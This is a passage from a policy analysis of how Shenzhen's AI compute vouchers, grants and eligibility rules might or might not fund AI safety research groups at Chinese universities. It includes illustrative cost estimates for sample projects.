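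Shenzhen is the best place to attempt an estimate because its rules name universities. The 500 million yuan is a cap on support for developing and training AI models, not actual voucher spending. The city pays redeemed vouchers out of its science and technology R&D fund, according to the March 2026 redemption guide from 深圳市科技创新局. The budget report in the city's gazette, 深圳市人民政府公报 (2026), puts that fund at 9.1 billion yuan in 2026. Vouchers would take up about 5.5 percent of the fund if they reached the cap, but the budget report does not list voucher spending separately.

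The city and its districts planned to raise 4.5 billion yuan of policy money in 2025, but that figure is too broad to use here. 环球网 reported that the city's AI office announced it along with model vouchers, corpus vouchers and other subsidies for companies.

The share of vouchers redeemed is hard to work out from one year's accounts, because one round can pay for work from three calendar years. The March 2026 round accepted computing that providers had completed between 31 July 2024 and 12 April 2026. Suppose the city budgets 500 million yuan for vouchers in each of 2025 and 2026, and pays out 100 million yuan of its 2025 vouchers in 2025 and another 150 million in 2026. It has redeemed half of the 2025 budget, but dividing the 2026 payments by the 2026 budget would give 30 percent.

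The split of R&D spending in Shenzhen is the nearest available guide to universities' share of voucher money, but it is a poor one. According to the gazette, companies account for at least 93 percent of that spending, which leaves at most 7 percent for universities, research institutes and everyone else. Universities' share of voucher money could be several times higher or lower than that. The cap of 10 million yuan per claimant would raise their share because it limits large companies more than universities, while campus clusters would lower it because a university with its own chips has less need to rent.

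There is no usable figure for the share of Shenzhen's computing vouchers that goes to safety research. Safety-related topics accounted for 2 to 7 percent of the money available in Shanghai's two 2025 research calls, but that is a poor basis for estimating Shenzhen's share. Shanghai chose the topics for its calls, whereas voucher applicants choose their own, and a safety experiment may need far more or far less computing than the average project.

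A range would be meaningless because three factors are unknown. If Shenzhen redeemed half of the 500 million yuan, universities received 2 percent of the redeemed amount, and 1 percent of the universities' share went to safety research, safety groups would get 50,000 yuan a year. If the figures were 90, 20 and 10 percent, they would get 9 million yuan. All six percentages are invented, but the published evidence does not rule out either result.

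A single group could also change the total for safety groups. If a safety group in Shenzhen carried out the ten training runs described earlier three times in a year, it would rent 1.92 million yuan of computing and save up to 960,000 yuan. That saving is less than 0.2 percent of the city's 500 million yuan, so it could be too small to notice even in an accurate average for all universities.

The cap limits each university to 10 million yuan a year. A safety group could receive all of it only if it rented 20 million yuan of computing and no other laboratory at the university claimed anything. At 200 yuan per card-day, 20 million yuan would keep about 274 chips running all year, and few academic groups work on that scale.

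### Where the safety groups are

The six universities are Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Most of them are in the wrong city to claim a voucher easily:

- Peking and Tsinghua have their main campuses in Beijing, where the main voucher excludes universities.
- Zhejiang University could not claim Hangzhou's own voucher under the 2024 rules. It might be able to claim the national voucher through the city.
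- Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong can probably apply in Shanghai, although the forms suit companies better.
- The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is in a city that names universities as eligible.

Some universities have campuses in more than one city, such as Tsinghua, whose graduate school in Shenzhen is expanding with the city's help. But a Tsinghua safety group in Beijing could not have Shenzhen cover its computing costs without local partners, because the project leader and two main members must work full-time in Shenzhen. The group would need colleagues at the Shenzhen campus to lead the project.

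### The missing award lists

Shenzhen's procedure should produce public lists of voucher recipients, because the city's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局) posts proposed awards for comment before it issues vouchers and again before it pays for them. The October 2025 redemption round was the third that year, according to the bureau's guide, and that month's application round was the year's second. Including the March 2026 redemption round, there have been at least six rounds since the start of 2025.

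No recipient list from any of these rounds could be found, so it is unknown how many universities were among the recipients or what they received. The missing lists don't show that universities received nothing. The bureau may have posted the lists where search engines don't reach, or removed them once the comment period ended.

The bureau (深圳市科技创新局) publishes such lists for other schemes, including much smaller ones. Its 2025 list of proposed awards for young innovators gives a project title, an organization or team, and an amount for each award. The first 15 awards are for 5,000 yuan each, including one for a team from Sun Yat-sen University's medical school that is developing an inhaled asthma treatment. A voucher list in the same format would show which universities had vouchers, what they were worth and roughly what the computing was for.

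Lists of vouchers granted should name universities, since they apply for the vouchers, but redemption lists might name only the chip providers, who apply for redemption. A researcher who found only cloud companies on a redemption list could easily conclude that no university had benefited, even if several of those companies had supplied universities.

Even a list of project titles would leave some doubt about how much of the support goes to safety research. A project called "Trustworthy large model training" could be research on honesty or the development of a filter for banned content. A medical project might include a safety experiment that its title doesn't mention, such as a study of whether a diagnostic model flags uncertain diagnoses. But titles are usually enough to identify the promising cases, which someone could then check against the group's papers.

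The recipients of Shanghai's compute vouchers are also unknown. The city's published lists for its older innovation vouchers don't help identify them. The first nine users on the technical services list for one 2024 batch, *2024年度第三批上海市科技创新券兑付清单（技术服务类）*, are all companies, and most of them bought patent analyses.

A list of national voucher recipients would be more useful for this question than a list of Hangzhou's recipients. Hangzhou's draft named universities as eligible for the national voucher, but no university should be on the city's own list if it followed its 2024 rules.

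### What funding statements could add

Researchers usually name their grants at the end of a paper, so the 2025 and 2026 papers from these six universities could show which safety groups have local support. No count of these statements is available, so the shares of local, national, company and undisclosed funding are unknown. It is also unclear whether any of the five places has designated a key laboratory for AI safety at a university.

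A count based on papers' funding statements would probably miss some vouchers, because Shenzhen pays the chip provider rather than the university. A professor who got half the computing free this way might have no grant number to cite and might not think to mention the voucher. Funding statements should be more reliable for research grants, which funders normally expect researchers to acknowledge.

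The number of papers is also a poor measure of the amount of money. Suppose one group acknowledges a 500,000 yuan city grant in eight papers and another acknowledges a 5 million yuan national grant in one. Counting papers would make local support look eight times as common as national support, although the national grant was ten times as large. Safety papers may also acknowledge grants awarded for other work. If a robotics grant pays a doctoral student who also writes a paper on deceptive language models, that paper may acknowledge the grant too.

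Campus computing could instead inflate a count, because Hangzhou Dianzi University's free chip time for papers gives researchers a reason to acknowledge even a few hours. A missing funding statement is also ambiguous, since authors often omit it from early versions submitted for anonymous review.

### Three projects under Shenzhen's rules

The voucher might not cover a safety group's projects, even if its university is eligible. The table applies Shenzhen's 2025 rules to three typical safety projects, assuming that the university rents no other computing that year and that a card-day costs 200 yuan.

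| Project | Approximate cost | Permitted use? | Reaches the 500,000 yuan minimum? | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a large model to be honest, in ten runs | 640,000 yuan | yes | yes | 320,000 yuan |
| Testing how four finished models behave as agents | 10,000 yuan | no | no | nothing |
| Studying how a small finished model represents false statements | 200 to 400 yuan | no | no | nothing |

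The fine-tuning project qualifies because it trains a large model and the bill is high enough, but the same research on a smaller scale would not qualify. The flattery experiment described earlier needs 200 chip-hours, which cost about 1,667 yuan at this price. A university would have to run 300 such experiments in a year to reach the minimum.

A safety group may also need an ethics review that a company adapting a model for customer service would not, because safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive in order to study how to detect deception. In its October 2025 application guide, 深圳市科技创新局 listed clinical, biological, information and ecological work as examples of research that might raise ethics or safety questions. Its redemption guides from October 2025 and March 2026 add AI to the examples. Where national rules require a review, the provider's claim must include the approval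 or an ethics committee's opinion. A group that read only the application guide might finish its training before learning that the provider needed this document.

The testing project fails mainly because the voucher pays for running a model only to check the results of training. Suppose a group gives four existing models 1,000 tasks to complete as agents, lets each model try every task 50 times, and uses 200,000 tokens per attempt:

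1,000 × 50 × 4 × 200,000 = 40 billion tokens

At the DeepSeek price quoted earlier, this costs about 10,000 yuan. Not having a voucher would hardly stop a study this cheap, although the same study would cost much more with an expensive model. A group might also need to rent chips to run a very large model, so that it can see reasoning that the model's developer normally hides. Renting sixteen chips for 60 days would cost 192,000 yuan, and the voucher would cover none of it.

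Testing had a slightly better chance of qualifying in 2024, when 深圳市科技创新局 still let universities spend the voucher on existing models to develop applications. A group building a service that checks medical models for hospitals could have argued that this was an application, but a group measuring deception for a research paper probably could not.

Many safety projects combine testing with training, and their eligibility depends on which costs the bureau counts. Suppose a group signs a 600,000 yuan contract, with 400,000 for running a finished model to collect examples of deceptive answers and 200,000 for fine-tuning another large model to recognize them. If the bureau counts only the training and tests of the new model, only 200,000 yuan qualifies and the university gets nothing. If it accepts the whole contract as training, the university can save 300,000 yuan. 深圳市科技创新局 requires approved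 providers to have a platform that logs chip use, so the group could not easily hide the difference between the two uses.

The study of a model's internals meets neither requirement. It runs a finished model and fits a simple classifier to the results, which takes one chip a day or two. But some research on internals does involve substantial training. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, and a group may train many of them on one large model. This work might qualify, because the list of permitted training in the bureau's guides ends with 等 ("and so on"). However, a reviewer could reasonably object that a sparse autoencoder is not a large model.

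The group would have a stronger case for using the voucher if it studied a model it had trained. For example, it could fine-tune a large model to be honest and record the internal activity of each saved version to see whether the training changed how the model represents false statements. That is arguably a check on training results, which the voucher covers. The same measurements on a model downloaded from a company would not be covered.

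Shenzhen's voucher is therefore much better suited to safety research that changes large models than to research that examines them. It is unknown how much of the safety research at Chinese universities is of each kind, so the fit test cannot be used to estimate the missing share that goes to safety.

### Do the rules keep safety groups out?

The eligibility rules could explain a low share for safety groups. Peking, Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities are ineligible for their own cities' main vouchers, and in Shenzhen, two of the three projects in the table do not qualify.

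The requirement for three full-time members in Shenzhen could exclude some of the remaining groups. A company with three engineers can meet it easily, but a new safety group may consist of one professor and several doctoral students, who are usually not employees. To qualify, the group would have to bring in two colleagues, who might have little to do with the research.

Research grants in Shenzhen were also a poor fit until recently. 深圳市科技创新局 planned up to 309 projects in eleven fields for the first round of its 2025 key industry programme. The only field named after AI covered embodied intelligence and AI that runs on local devices. A university group that tested language models had no obvious place to apply, even if it had a company partner and matching funds.

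That changed in 2026, when the bureau added a broader AI field that includes model safety and evaluation. This made it easier for safety groups to qualify for grants, though qualifying for vouchers has become harder since 2024.

Few of these rules are specific to safety. A chemist who uses a trained model to predict molecular properties faces the same limit on running models, and any small laboratory can fall short of the minimum bill. The rules explain well why many safety groups would not use a voucher, but they don't show that safety groups use vouchers less than other university researchers do. Nobody has published figures on voucher use for either group.

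### Do general grants already pay for the work?

A safety researcher can be funded without a grant that has "safety" in its title. A natural science grant can pay for a study of how models represent facts, and a university can pay the researcher's salary from its ordinary budget. If most safety groups get their money this way, a search for safety funding would find almost nothing, even if the groups were well supported.

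These general sources are much larger than the voucher. Shenzhen's 2026 budget includes 5.57 billion yuan for universities based on student numbers and another 7.53 billion for developing higher education, according to the gazette. The total, 13.1 billion yuan, is about 26 times the 500 million yuan ceiling that covers vouchers. The city also requires at least 30 percent of its R&D fund, or 2.73 billion yuan, to go to basic and applied basic research, and plans at least 180 basic research projects this year.

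Almost all of this money goes to other subjects, because it supports everything from music to medicine. But if a city-funded university employs one professor who studies AI safety, some local money already reaches the field. That money would not appear on a voucher list or in a count of safety topics.

A modest grant can be worth more than a voucher. Shenzhen's key natural science projects can each receive up to 2 million yuan, about twice the 960,000 yuan that the busy training group could save in a year with vouchers. A grant can also normally pay for more than computing.

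National grants may also reduce the need for local money. Institutions in Shenzhen won 1,643 projects from the National Natural Science Foundation of China in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024. A safety group with one of these grants could do its work without applying to the city, so a small local contribution would not necessarily mean the group was short of money.

This explanation's weak point is its assumption that safety researchers win general grants. None of the 16 computing and AI topics in Shenzhen's 2026 natural science call is about robustness or explainability, so a safety group would have to fit its work under another heading. In the report for 2026, also in the gazette, the mayor promises to explore a way of choosing "non-consensus" projects, on which reviewers disagree. That could help researchers who study problems that products don't yet have, but the report gives no terms.

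Safety groups probably get more local money from general funding than from vouchers, because general funding is much larger and pays salaries. How much more is unknown. Funding statements would show some of the grants but not the salaries.

### Is computing the main limit?

Some safety groups may not apply for vouchers because they don't need many chips. The flattery experiment costs 600 yuan on Hangzhou Dianzi's campus cluster. At Tsinghua, the basic allowance of 1,000 yuan per person would cover the study of a small model's internals. Peking University's coding agent has a monthly limit, but staff and students can ask for more when they reach it, according to the 澎湃新闻 news report *高校向学生发Token*.

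Computing also accounts for little of the time such work takes. Suppose a doctoral student spends three months on the flattery experiment, from choosing the training data to writing the paper. On four chips, the 200 chip-hours take just over two days, or about 2 percent of that time. Doubling the number of chips would save the student about a day, while help from a good supervisor or an engineer who had run similar experiments might save weeks.

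Shenzhen as a whole also has enough computing for academic work. The city had 16.5 exaflops of AI computing in 2025 and plans to add 11 more in 2026, according to the gazette. If the 64 chips in the fine-tuning project were A100s, they would supply about 0.02 exaflops, or roughly 0.1 percent of the 2025 total.

If AI safety groups are limited mainly by a lack of people, local funding for recruitment and training matters more than compute vouchers. The city has set aside 7.5 billion yuan to attract and train skilled people in 2026. Its universities admitted 42.3 percent more new doctoral students in 2025 than the year before, and the city has started a programme to train outstanding AI researchers. A few of these students choosing AI safety could help a small group more than a voucher would, but it is unknown how many have done so.

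This explanation is convincing for the testing and internals projects in the table, where computing costs little compared with people's time. It is less convincing for the whole field, because groups without much computing tend to choose questions they can answer with little computing. Their low computing bills might therefore be a result of a shortage rather than evidence against one. For example, a professor who has given up on training large models would not be counted as needing chips.

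It is impossible to tell from prices alone how many groups have changed their plans because they lack chips. Surveys of Chinese safety researchers, or their own accounts of what holds them back, would be better evidence. But a lack of computing power can clearly limit research that trains large models repeatedly, since one of Shanghai's 500,000 yuan grants would not pay for the ten training runs.
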